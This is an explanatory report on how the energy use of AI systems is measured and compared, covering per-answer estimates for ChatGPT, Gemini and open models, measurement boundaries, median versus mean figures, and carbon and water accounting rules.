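# Comparing the energy use of AI systems: per-task figures, national estimates and reporting rules

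## What an energy figure for AI counts

Large artificial intelligence (AI) systems run in data centres, buildings that house servers and the equipment that cools and powers them. According to *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* (2026), the International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The agency expects AI-focused sites to use about 465 TWh of the 2030 total.

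Companies and researchers also publish per-task figures, which are much smaller and give the energy used for a single answer, image or coding job, usually in watt-hours (Wh). Published figures for one short chat answer differ by a factor of a hundred, and projections of data-centre electricity for 2030 differ by a factor of almost forty. In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, Bahi (2026) attributes most of the disagreement over single answers to differences in which equipment authors count and which piece of work they measure, choices they often leave unstated.

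### Power and energy, training and inference

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A heater with a power of 1,000 watts that runs for an hour uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour (kWh). Households pay for the energy they use, but grid operators have to supply enough power at every moment, so they measure demand in megawatts and gigawatts.

Bahi gives a simple way to convert daily energy use into average power. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day on AI, they use 24 billion Wh in 24 hours, an average draw of one billion watts, or one gigawatt. That is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Demand at the busiest hour can be well above this average.

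Training is the computation that produces a model from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Developers train a model once or at intervals, while inference goes on all day. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that inference can reach 90% of a model's lifetime energy use. The split depends on whether "training" includes the small-scale experiments, failed runs and generation of artificial training data that precede the final training run. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a proposed accounting framework for companies, cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which final runs made up a minority of developers' research computing.

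### The functional unit

Life cycle assessment, the standard method for adding up a product's environmental impacts from raw material to disposal, starts from a functional unit, which is the exact piece of work a figure refers to. The choice of unit depends on who is asking. *Evaluation of ML Resource Utilization Requires Model Life Cycle Assessment* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer might use a set of trained models, while a customer might use a batch of processed queries. Papers also use the term differently. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to one AI computer in a data centre, although the paper's main result is energy per prompt.

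Energy use can be measured per token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* uses emissions per million tokens because providers bill by the token, so customers already have the counts. But different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and writing a token takes more energy than reading one (that framework assumes three times as much). A model that gives needlessly long answers can also look efficient per token. *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) partly addresses these problems by comparing only tokens that systems produce under the same quality and speed requirements.

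The "query" is an even looser unit. A two-line reply counts as one query, and so does an agentic task, in which one request sets off many model calls and tool uses. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts the number of calls per agentic request at 5 to more than 50. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, therefore argues for measuring energy per completed task, including retries, searches and tool calls. This is closer to what a user wants, but somebody has to decide when a task is complete, and there is no auditable measure of the quality of a model's output.

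### The measurement boundary

The measurement boundary is the list of equipment and activities whose energy a figure includes. Bahi records five components for every estimate: accelerators, the rest of the server, idle capacity, facility overhead and embodied impact. A hypothetical server illustrates how the first four affect a per-task figure.

Accelerators are the specialised chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), that do most of a model's computation. If the accelerators in a server draw 5.6 kilowatts while it serves 30,000 answers an hour, they use 5,600 watt-hours (Wh) in that hour, or about 0.19 Wh per answer.

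The AI chips cannot work without the rest of the server, which includes ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Counting this equipment raises the power draw to 8.0 kW and the energy figure to 0.27 Wh. The equipment uses 30% of the server's power here, about the same share that Elsworth and colleagues measured at Google, though *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* gives 10 to 20% as typical.

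Idle capacity is the machines that an operator keeps switched on for traffic peaks and failures but that are not currently serving users. If this server's share of their power draw is 0.8 kW, the total is 8.8 kW and each answer uses 0.29 Wh.

The data centre building also uses energy, for cooling, power conversion and the like. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy of its computing equipment, so a PUE of 1.1 means the building adds 10%. Adding that 10% brings the hypothetical server to 9.7 kW and 0.32 Wh per answer.

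| What the figure includes (invented example) | Power | Energy per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only | 5.6 kW | 0.19 Wh |
| + rest of the server | 8.0 kW | 0.27 Wh |
| + idle capacity | 8.8 kW | 0.29 Wh |
| + facility overhead, PUE 1.1 | 9.7 kW | 0.32 Wh |

The total for the facility is the electricity used by the computing equipment multiplied by PUE, so any error in the equipment figure carries through to the total, as *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* (2025) points out. PUE also varies. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* uses 1.10 for the largest cloud companies and 1.56, a global industry average, where the provider is unknown. At 1.56, the same answer would take 0.46 Wh.

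The widest boundary in the table gives a figure 1.7 times the narrowest, far short of a hundredfold difference. Model size, answer length and the number of requests sharing the machine can change the figure much more. If the invented server drew the same power but handled only 3,000 answers an hour, each would take 3.2 Wh. Operators avoid this higher energy use per answer by batching, or processing many requests at once. Tests that run one request at a time don't measure the saving.

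A boundary must also specify which computations belong to the service. Smaller models may check a request for safety, choose which model handles it and screen the output. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* calls the set of computations counted the workload boundary and describes it as less settled than the list of equipment. Elsworth and colleagues count such supporting models.

### Embodied impact and the share of training

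Embodied impact is the environmental effect of making the hardware, spread over its working life. *BIRDS* (2026), a study of AI and biodiversity, also includes transport and disposal, while the industry method used in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* excludes disposal. Analysts usually express embodied impact as carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), a measure that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale, so it seldom appears in watt-hour figures.

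The invented server allows a rough estimate of manufacturing emissions per answer. Eight accelerators like Nvidia's H100, at 700 watts each, would draw its 5.6 kW. The framework assumes that manufacturing one such accelerator emits 164 kg CO2e and that it lasts four years and is busy half the time. Eight accelerators would then account for about 1,300 kg, or 2.5 milligrams for each of some 526 million answers. Servers, racks and buildings add another 25 to 40%. Generating the electricity for one answer emits about 110 milligrams on a grid that emits 345 grams per kWh.

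*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training* cites earlier analyses of office and business computing equipment in which manufacturing made up only 2 to 8% of lifetime emissions. It also cites a study of Google's TPUs that attributed 90% of emissions to operation, or 70% after crediting clean-power contracts. Manufacturing accounts for a larger share of emissions when electricity is cleaner, or when such contracts allow it to be counted as cleaner.

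Fernandez and colleagues combine all of this in one formula:

*cost per unit = inference + embodied cost × (hardware time used ÷ hardware lifespan) + (experiments + training) ÷ lifetime inferences*

Training emissions per token are hard to estimate because they depend on how many tokens a model serves over its lifetime, which providers treat as a trade secret. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assumes that training a leading model emits 10,000 tonnes of CO2e and that the model serves 100 trillion tokens, which gives 0.1 kg per million tokens. If the model served a tenth as many tokens before being replaced, the figure would be 1 kg. In the paper's worked example, training makes up between 32% and 56% of a customer's footprint, depending on this assumption. The paper recommends that developers report training on a separate line until there is an agreed convention.

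### Median and mean

Some requests use far more energy than others, so anyone publishing a single figure has to choose how to summarize them. If nine out of ten requests use 0.3 Wh each and the other uses 30 Wh, the median (the middle value when they are ranked) is 0.3 Wh, while the mean (the total divided by ten) is about 3.3 Wh.

Elsworth and colleagues report a median because a few extreme requests pull the mean far from what a typical user causes. The median is reasonable for describing a typical request, but it doesn't work for calculating totals. If nine in ten requests use 0.3 Wh and the tenth uses 30 Wh, a million requests use about 3,300 kWh, whereas multiplying the median by a million gives 300 kWh. The median would also stay the same if the heavy requests grew from 30 to 300 Wh. Calculating a total from a per-request figure requires the mean for the same mix of requests.

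### From electricity to carbon and water

Carbon and water don't have to be metered separately for each answer, because both can be calculated from the electricity used. For water, Elsworth and colleagues multiply the energy of the computing equipment, excluding the building's overhead, by the water that Google's data centres consume per kWh, which was 1.15 litres in 2024. The invented answer would come to about a third of a millilitre, excluding the water that power stations consume. Fernandez and colleagues say that estimates of AI's water use have differed by orders of magnitude partly because some include power stations' water and others don't.

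Carbon emissions are estimated by multiplying energy use by the emissions per kWh. The GHG Protocol, one of the most widely used frameworks for corporate greenhouse-gas accounts, has two methods for calculating that rate. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grids on which an organisation operates. The market-based method uses the electricity it has contracted to buy, so a company that pays for enough wind or solar power can report very low emissions on a grid that burns a lot of coal. The current rules, from 2015, require companies to report both figures where contract information exists.

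Location-based and market-based figures can differ widely. Elsworth and colleagues put Google's 2024 emissions at 345 grams of CO2e per kWh location-based and 94 market-based, and use the market-based figure for their results. The invented answer would emit 0.11 grams by the first figure and 0.03 by the second, for the same electricity. The technology company Meta published training emissions for its Llama 3.3 model of 11,390 tonnes location-based and zero market-based.

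There is disagreement over how closely an electricity contract should match actual consumption. Under annual matching, a data centre can count solar power generated at noon in summer against electricity it used on a winter night. The GHG Protocol proposed that large organisations match their consumption hour by hour, using sources that could plausibly deliver power to the place of use. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports low support for both requirements among nearly 1,100 responses. Many respondents argued that the market-based method records purchases, so no physical link to consumption is necessary, and some feared that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power. Supporters thought the change would make the accounts better reflect when and where companies use electricity. In July 2026 the organisation's standards board ordered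 further work on several alternatives. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reports that the new standard is expected in 2027, after a second consultation.

Watt-hours are a safer measure than carbon emissions for comparing the efficiency of AI systems, because a new power contract can lower a carbon figure without any change in how the machines run.

### Who uses the figures

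A person choosing between AI systems wants to know which one will do the same job with the least energy. To allow that comparison, the figures need a common functional unit and boundary, and the systems' answers have to be of similar quality. Mytton finds that the figures from OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral can't be compared this way because they differ in boundary, workload and unit. Whether training belongs in the comparison is arguable. The Green Software Foundation's *SCI for AI Specification Ratified* describes an industry standard with two scores, one for providers that covers development and training, and one for consumers that covers inference and monitoring. The foundation divided the scores according to which emissions each group can reduce.

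An organisation keeping accounts needs to know how much energy all of its AI use consumed this year, and how much carbon it emitted. A figure for a typical request is of little help. The organisation needs its own volume of use, a mean energy per unit of use that suits its models, and the emissions factor of the grid that powers them. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* works through an imaginary firm that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model. The firm's emissions are 13.4 tonnes when calculated from the bill alone, but 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes when calculated from its token counts. Even the second estimate relies on default values because, as *Accounting for AI Inference in Corporate GHG Inventories* notes, providers publish no factor that an outsider could apply to another model or region. That paper settles for a number that an auditor can trace, and does not claim that the number matches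 metered energy.

A government planning a grid needs to know how much power data centres will use, where and by what year. That figure includes all the power used for training and by idle machines, whoever is responsible for them. Planners mostly rely on bottom-up estimates, which are calculated from equipment counts, power draw and hours of use. Fernandez and colleagues accept that these sector-wide estimates are critical, since grid infrastructure takes years to build. But they object that the estimates' broad assumptions about chips hide individual workloads, so nobody can see what effect a more efficient model would have.

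Planners, organisations that use AI and people comparing products need different kinds of disclosure. Facility reporting gives the energy used by each data centre. It shows planners where the load is, but a site may serve thousands of customers and many models at once, so its total doesn't show how much energy each one accounts for. Model reporting gives the energy used by each AI model. An organisation could combine this with its own records of use if the figure covers inference as well as training. People comparing products need task reporting, which gives the energy used per unit of service that users receive.

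## Estimating a ChatGPT answer from outside: from 3 watt-hours to 0.3

In 2023, OpenAI had published no measurements of ChatGPT's energy use, so any figure from outside the company had to be an estimate. One method is to estimate the service's total electricity use and divide it by the number of requests. The other is to multiply the time a single answer occupies a chip by the power the chip draws.

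### De Vries's division

The widely repeated figure of 3 Wh per answer comes from de Vries's 2023 commentary in *Joule*, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*. De Vries used the research firm SemiAnalysis's figures of 3,617 servers needed to run ChatGPT, each with eight Nvidia A100 chips, and 195 million requests a day. Each server draws at most 6.5 kW.

*3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours = 564,000 kWh a day*

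*564 million Wh ÷ 195 million requests = 2.9 Wh per request*

Servers rarely run at their maximum power, and de Vries accordingly wrote "at most" 2.9 Wh.

Both of SemiAnalysis's numbers were estimates. In *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, Patel and Ahmad (2023) estimated ChatGPT's cost in dollars. They got 195 million requests by assuming 13 million daily users and 15 responses each. They then worked out how many servers those responses would need, assuming a model with 175 billion parameters (the numerical weights set during training), 2,000 tokens per response and hardware that sat idle half the time. De Vries's division cancels out the number of users, leaving their guess about the computation behind one response. Patel and Ahmad invited readers to challenge their assumptions.

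The largest known error is in the assumed length of the answer. Two thousand tokens is about 1,500 words, while the average response in a large collection of chatbot conversations published by Chiang and colleagues was between 260 and 270 tokens. The estimate also assumed that servers run at full power, but later measurements found that servers answering requests draw around 70% of their maximum. If energy rises in proportion to the length of the answer, correcting these two inputs alone reduces the estimate from 2.9 Wh to about 0.27 Wh. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the other inputs, including the size of the model. The calculation also left out cooling and the rest of the building, which made the estimate lower.

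Two comparisons seemed to support the figure at the time, but both had limitations. The chairman of Google's parent company had said that an exchange with a language model would probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search, and Google had put a search at 0.3 Wh, which again gives 3 Wh. But the chairman was talking about money, not energy, and Google's number dated from 2009. De Vries also cited a measurement of BLOOM, an open research model that used 914 kWh for 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. However, the machine running BLOOM received only 558 requests an hour and processed them one at a time.

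### Epoch AI's calculation from a single answer

In February 2025 Epoch AI took the second route. Its *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates the figure for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, from five inputs.

The first is the length of the answer, which Epoch set at 500 tokens, deliberately above the measured average.

The second is the size of the model. Writing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for every active parameter. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's size, so Epoch used 400 billion parameters, the top of its own range. It assumed that the model was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, and that a quarter of the parameters were active. That gives 100 billion active parameters, 200 billion operations per token and 100 trillion operations for the whole answer.

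The third factor is the speed of the chip. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the answer would take a tenth of a second of chip time.

No chip reaches that speed when serving a language model, because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. The fourth input, utilisation, is the share of the theoretical speed the chip achieves. Epoch assumed 10%, which raises the chip time to one second, and supported this figure with market prices. Companies that sell access to the open model Llama 3.1 405B charged an average of $3.50 per million output tokens, while renting the chips to produce them would cost about 22 cents at full speed. The sixteenfold gap corresponds to a utilisation of about 13% on the scale Epoch used for GPT-4o. This assumes that the companies make no profit. If they do, utilisation is higher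 and the energy per answer is lower.

The last input is power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,500 watts including its share of the power used by the server and the building. Epoch assumed that the equipment draws 70% of that on average, or 1,050 watts.

*1 second × 1,050 watts = 1,050 watt-seconds, or about 0.3 Wh*

The whole difference from the older estimate comes from chip time. SemiAnalysis's 28,936 chips, running all day to serve 195 million requests, spend 12.8 seconds on each request, compared with one second in Epoch's estimate. Shorter answers account for a factor of 4, fewer active parameters for a factor of 1.75, and faster, better-used chips for most of the rest. Epoch's power per chip is higher than de Vries's 812 watts because the H100 draws more power and Epoch included the building's power use.

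Utilisation is probably the least certain of the five inputs. With everything else fixed, a utilisation of 5% would double the result to 0.6 Wh. A utilisation of 30%, at the low end of what developers achieve in training, would cut it to 0.1 Wh. Epoch considered combinations of assumptions that gave results from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

Long inputs take much more energy. Epoch calculated that a question accompanied by 10,000 tokens of text, the length of a long magazine article, would take around 2.5 Wh, and one with 100,000 tokens almost 40 Wh. Epoch assumed a method that compares every input token with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the input's length. More efficient methods exist, but Epoch did not know whether OpenAI used them. The model processes the document only once, so later questions about it use less energy.

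### Altman's 0.34 Wh

On 10 June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post about the future of AI that the average ChatGPT query uses "about 0.34 watt-hours", roughly what an oven uses in a little over a second (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman did not explain how the figure was calculated, and no technical report accompanied the post.

Mytton welcomed the number in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query* and listed what remains unclear. A query could be one exchange or a whole conversation, and it may or may not include searching the web, reading a PDF or making an image. Altman did not name the model or the period, or say whether the figure covers cooling, networking, storage or training.

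Any estimate of ChatGPT's total energy use based on Altman's 0.34 Wh figure depends on what he meant by an "average" query. OpenAI reported 2.5 billion queries a day in July 2025. If 0.34 Wh is the mean over all of them, they used about 850,000 kWh a day, an average draw of 35 megawatts. If Altman meant a typical query, the total could be several times larger. OpenAI presumably had meter readings, which outside estimators lack, but readers can't tell whether the 0.34 Wh figure came from them.

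### The Microsoft study

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, replaced the guesses about model size and utilisation with measured throughput, the number of tokens that a fully loaded machine writes per second. All eight authors work for Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, but they used only open models and public data. Their paper appeared in *Joule*, like de Vries's, and rests on one formula:

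*energy per answer (Wh) = PUE × power of the machine (kW) × tokens in the answer ÷ tokens per second ÷ 3.6*

A machine with eight H100s has a maximum power of 11.3 kW and draws about 7.9 kW at 70% of that. If it generates 2,500 tokens a second across all its users, in a building with a PUE of 1.2, a 300-token answer uses about 1.14 kJ, or 0.32 Wh (1 Wh is 3.6 kJ).

Oviedo and colleagues took the throughput from Nvidia's published benchmarks of its own chips. For each model, they drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE, because all three vary in practice. The median estimate was 0.31 Wh per answer for three open models with more than 200 billion parameters, with answers of a median length of 300 tokens. The middle half of the estimates lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

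They concluded that estimates based on small tests, without the batching and specialised software of a large service, overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. In the preprint, they compared their 0.07 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B, a smaller open model, with an International Energy Agency estimate of about 1.25 Wh, an 18-fold gap. They calculated the factor of 4 to 20 against their own estimation model, which assumes busy machines. A hospital that runs an open model on its own server for a few dozen staff may well use as much energy per answer as in the small tests.

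Long answers change the result more than anything else in the study. "Test-time scaling" in the title means letting a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. With a median of 5,000 tokens, the median energy rises to 3.91 Wh, which is 13 times the energy of the short answer for roughly 15 times the tokens. Energy rises slightly less than the token count because the model spreads the work of reading the question over more output.

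The true increase is probably larger, because the formula holds throughput constant for very long answers, while real machines slow down as the text they keep in memory grows. In Nvidia's own figures, throughput for Llama 3.1 405B already falls from 4,572 to 2,911 tokens a second when the output goes from about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. Long inputs also reduce throughput. The main analysis fixes the question at 500 tokens, but the same model produces only 579 output tokens a second when it reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500.

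The September 2025 preprint gives slightly higher medians of 0.34 Wh for short answers and 4.32 Wh for long ones. The 0.34 Wh figure matches Altman's, but this is a coincidence in a distribution this wide, and the revision changed the figure. The factors of 4 to 20 and 13 are the same in both versions.

The mean is also higher than the median. The *Joule* version estimates that a billion short queries a day use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, or 0.73 Wh each, more than twice the headline median. Part of the gap is a 31% allowance for networking, spare machines and quiet hours, which the per-query figure leaves out. The rest comes from the minority of long answers. If Altman's "average" of 0.34 Wh is a mean that covers all the equipment, it should be compared with 0.73 Wh, and the two figures agree less well. If one query in ten is long, the daily total rises to about 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

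### Estimating energy from response speed

In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham and colleagues estimated the energy used per answer from how fast a model replies, which any customer can time. They calculated the duration of an answer from public data on the delay before the first token and the speed of the tokens that follow. They then multiplied the duration by PUE and by the power of the machine they thought the provider was using. They assigned each answer only a share of that power, assuming a batch of eight requests.

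The method covers 30 models, including ones whose owners disclose nothing. GPT-4o uses an estimated 0.42 Wh for a short prompt with a 300-token answer. For a long prompt, with 10,000 tokens in and 1,500 out, the estimates are 25 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B and 29 Wh for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 when it runs on the servers of its Chinese developer, DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT-5, added later, uses an estimated 33.8 Wh for a long prompt with high reasoning effort.

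Jegham and colleagues present Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average query as validation of their own 0.42 Wh. But Altman never said how long an average query is, and they chose which of their prompts to compare with it. Their figure for a medium prompt to the same model is 1.2 Wh, three and a half times Altman's.

The assumed batch size of eight strongly affects the results. In the paper's sensitivity test on GPT-4o, a batch of four nearly doubled the energy and a batch of sixteen cut it by 43%. DeepSeek has published enough about its service to test the assumption. On one day in February 2025, according to *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), an average of 226.75 eight-chip machines generated 168 billion tokens, and users received 20 to 22 tokens a second. Each machine therefore generated about 8,600 tokens a second, enough for some 400 answers at once.

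De Vries's division works much better with these inputs, because DeepSeek counted them. Using the maximum power and the PUE that Jegham and colleagues assume for DeepSeek:

*226.75 machines × 10.2 kW × 24 hours × 1.27 = 70,500 kWh*

*70,500 kWh ÷ 168 billion tokens = 0.42 Wh per 1,000 tokens written*

An answer of 1,500 tokens would use 0.63 Wh, or about 1 Wh if reading a token used as much energy as writing one. R1 also writes reasoning tokens before its answer, but it would have to write about 69,000 tokens to use 29 Wh.

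Estimating energy use from response speed can even rank systems in the wrong order. When an operator runs more requests at once on a machine, each user waits longer but each token takes less energy. In a test reported in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. The chip's power draw does not fall nearly as much, so each token takes more energy. Yet the faster setting would appear more efficient under Jegham and colleagues' formula, which assumes a fixed batch size. They found that DeepSeek-R1 uses four times as much energy on DeepSeek's own servers as on Microsoft's, and attributed this to worse infrastructure, but larger batches on DeepSeek's servers would produce the same slow replies.

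### How much the agreement proves

By the end of 2025, several figures for a short text answer were close together, and Ritchie wrote in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that they seemed to converge around 0.3 Wh. One of them is Google's measured median of 0.24 Wh for its Gemini assistant. The outside estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch's estimate and the one by Oviedo and colleagues both assume H100 chips. Both also take the 70% power figure from measurements that Patel, Choukse and colleagues published in 2024 (a different Patel from the one at SemiAnalysis). Choukse is also an author of the *Joule* paper.

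The Epoch and Microsoft estimates assume different models but similar throughput. Epoch's inputs imply about 4,000 tokens a second for a machine with eight chips. The benchmarks behind the Microsoft study range from 1,300 to 5,200 tokens a second for the three large models, with questions of 500 tokens and answers of 2,000. Since both calculations also use similar power and answers of a few hundred tokens, their results were unlikely to differ much.

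Dividing each estimate by the length of its answer makes the role of length visible.

| Estimate | Tokens written | Energy per answer | Energy per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries, ChatGPT in 2023 | 2,000 | 2.9 Wh | 1.4 Wh |
| Epoch AI, GPT-4o | 500 | 0.3 Wh | 0.6 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues, short answer | 300 | 0.31 Wh | 1.0 Wh |
| Oviedo and colleagues, long answer | 5,000 | 3.9 Wh | 0.8 Wh |
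| *How Hungry is AI?*, GPT-4o, short prompt | 300 | 0.42 Wh | 1.4 Wh |
| *How Hungry is AI?*, DeepSeek-R1, long prompt | 1,500 | 29 Wh | 19 Wh |
| Division from DeepSeek's totals | 1,500 | 0.63 Wh | 0.4 Wh |

The discredited 3 Wh estimate and the 0.42 Wh estimate that supposedly confirms Altman's figure give the same energy per token. Most of the fall from 3 Wh to 0.3 Wh came from a better guess about the length of ChatGPT's answers.

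Comparing the methods on a model of known size is a better test. For a 300-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B, Jegham and colleagues estimate 2.2 Wh, about five times the 0.43 Wh given in the preprint of the Microsoft study. Their headline figures for a short answer, 0.42 and 0.34 Wh, are close only because the first is for GPT-4o and the second is for a group of three open models.

Real deployments suggest that the Microsoft estimate may be too high for some models. For DeepSeek-R1, it relies on a benchmark of 1,300 tokens a second from ten chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes an open-source system that reached 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip machine. This throughput and DeepSeek's own totals support the conclusion that a short answer from a large, busy service takes well under 1 Wh. They are better evidence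 for it than the convergence of the estimates, because the throughput comes from running systems.

The evidence about ChatGPT is weaker because its models and batch sizes remain unknown. A short answer is also becoming a less useful unit for measuring energy use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models general use as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and agentic use as up to 128,000 tokens in. Doubling the output would raise the 2025 estimate to 0.6 Wh, not counting the energy needed to process the input.

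## What Google and Mistral AI disclosed about their own models

A company that runs its own AI service can measure its energy use and count its prompts, which outsiders have to estimate. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues wrote in *Misinformation by Omission* (June 2025) that developers had become less open about environmental costs as their models grew. Within three months, Mistral AI and Google had published figures for their own assistants.

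### How Google measured a prompt

Elsworth and colleagues, who all work at Google, started with a list of every model behind the Gemini app, including the supporting models that route, rank and classify prompts. Google's records show which machines run each model, for how long, and how much of that time they sit idle. Sensors on the power supplies measure the electricity that the accelerators and the rest of the machine draw. The calculation is a division:

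*energy per prompt = (power of each machine × hours assigned to the model × PUE, summed over all machines) ÷ prompts served*

Google took the readings over a day or longer, so prompts that were only partly processed at the start or end make no real difference. To split the total into components, it subtracted the building's overhead and the energy used by idle machines, then divided the remainder between the accelerators and the ordinary processors and memory in proportion to the power each drew.

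Google does not measure the energy used by individual prompts. It divides each model's energy use by the number of prompts, so every prompt to the same model is assigned the same energy, whether the answer is one line or ten pages. This affects what Google means by a median. Elsworth and colleagues rank the models by average energy per prompt, then count prompts, starting with the most efficient model, until they reach half of the day's total. The published "median" is the average for the model they have reached at that point.

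Suppose a service sends 40% of prompts to a light model that uses 0.1 Wh per prompt, 35% to a medium one that uses 0.24 Wh and 25% to a heavy one that uses 3 Wh. The middle prompt goes to the medium model, so the published median is 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 0.87 Wh. If the operator moves 15% of all prompts from the medium to the light model, the median drops to 0.1 Wh, but the mean only falls to 0.85 Wh.

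### Why Google also has a figure of 0.10 Wh

The method gives 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, to imitate benchmark studies that measure only busy chips. Google's announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), describes 0.10 Wh as the result of counting only active accelerators. However, the accelerators use 0.14 Wh on average across Google's data centres, and the figure is lower partly because it covers only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt.

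| Component | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 Wh | 0.10 Wh |
| Processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 0.02 Wh |
| Building overhead | 0.02 Wh | 0.01 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh | 0.17 Wh |

The 0.24 Wh figure is 2.4 times the 0.10 Wh figure. The wider boundary accounts for a factor of 1.7 and the choice of sites for a factor of 1.4. Under the wider boundary, the best sites use about 30% less energy per prompt than the average.

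The wider boundary still leaves out the internet connection and the user's device, which Google does not control, and the network inside the data centre. Elsworth and colleagues call the internal network's energy use negligible for a text prompt but give no upper limit for it.

### Carbon and water

The median prompt emits 0.03 grams of CO2e by Google's count. Electricity accounts for 0.023 grams. The other 0.010 grams comes mostly from making the hardware. For the electricity, Elsworth and colleagues used Google's market-based factor for 2024. The location-based factor gives a much higher result:

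*market-based: 0.24 Wh × 94 g per kWh = 0.023 g*

*location-based: 0.24 Wh × 345 g per kWh = 0.083 g*

With the hardware added, the prompt emits 0.093 grams instead of 0.033, nearly three times as much for the same electricity.

In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton partly defends Google's choice of a market-based figure because it is an average across data centres worldwide. But he also wants location-based figures, because they show local effects and because leaving them out makes it easy to accuse Google of hiding emissions. Google would not need new data to supply them, since it already gives cloud customers location-based emissions calculated with hourly factors, according to its *Carbon Footprint reporting methodology*.

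The difference between the two methods has grown since. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on Alphabet, Google's parent company, puts the company's 2025 emissions from purchased energy at 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based method. The market-based figure is 93% lower than the location-based one in North America, but only 16% lower in Asia and the Pacific. Google's worldwide average is therefore a poor guide to the emissions of a prompt processed in an Asian data centre, even by the market-based method, which Google prefers.

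Google's water figure is 0.26 millilitres per Gemini query, or about five drops. It includes water that evaporates at the data centre, which is about 80% of what Google withdraws, but not the water that power stations use to generate the electricity. Mytton notes that companies commonly report only on-site water, though he thinks generation accounts for more of the total. People were still repeating the five-drop figure in November 2026, when Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reported researchers' objection that the real figure is far higher when power stations' water is included.

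### The 33-fold fall in a year

Elsworth and colleagues found that the energy used by the median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The 33-fold drop implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024, more than twice the 3 Wh that de Vries had given as a maximum for ChatGPT.

Emissions per prompt fell 44-fold, partly because Google's market-based emissions factor fell from 135 to 94 grams per kWh. The location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345 grams. Using that factor, emissions from electricity alone would have fallen about 35-fold, rather than the 47-fold Google reports.

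Google lists several technical causes:

- Mixture-of-experts models, the design that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o, need less computation for each prompt.
- Distillation uses a large model to train a smaller one, such as Gemini Flash, which then does the serving.
- Quantization stores numbers with fewer digits, so each calculation takes less energy.
- In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large one checks them together, which is cheaper than writing them one at a time.
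- Smaller models also allow larger batches at the same response speed.

Nobody outside Google can tell how much each of these contributed to the factor of 23. Some other items on the list are too old to explain a change within one year. They include the Transformer design, which nearly all language models share, and the efficiency of Google's newest chip compared with its first publicly available one.

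How Google calculates its median could also account for part of the fall. If the median prompt moved from a large model to a distilled one during the year, the published figure would have dropped sharply even if neither model had become more efficient. This switch can still be a real saving for users, and Vahdat and Dean write that response quality rose over the same period. But the energy used by the most demanding prompts may have fallen much less than 33-fold, or not at all.

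### Objections to Google's figure

Critics first object that they don't know what the median prompt is. Mytton considers the median a pragmatic choice for such uneven data and was impressed by the paper's detail, but he asked for percentiles and per-token figures. Readers can't compare the 0.24 Wh figure with the estimates for ChatGPT without knowing the length of the answer. If the typical answer is 300 tokens long, Gemini uses 0.8 Wh per 1,000 tokens written, about the same as in the Microsoft study, but that rises to 2.4 Wh if the answer is 100 tokens long.

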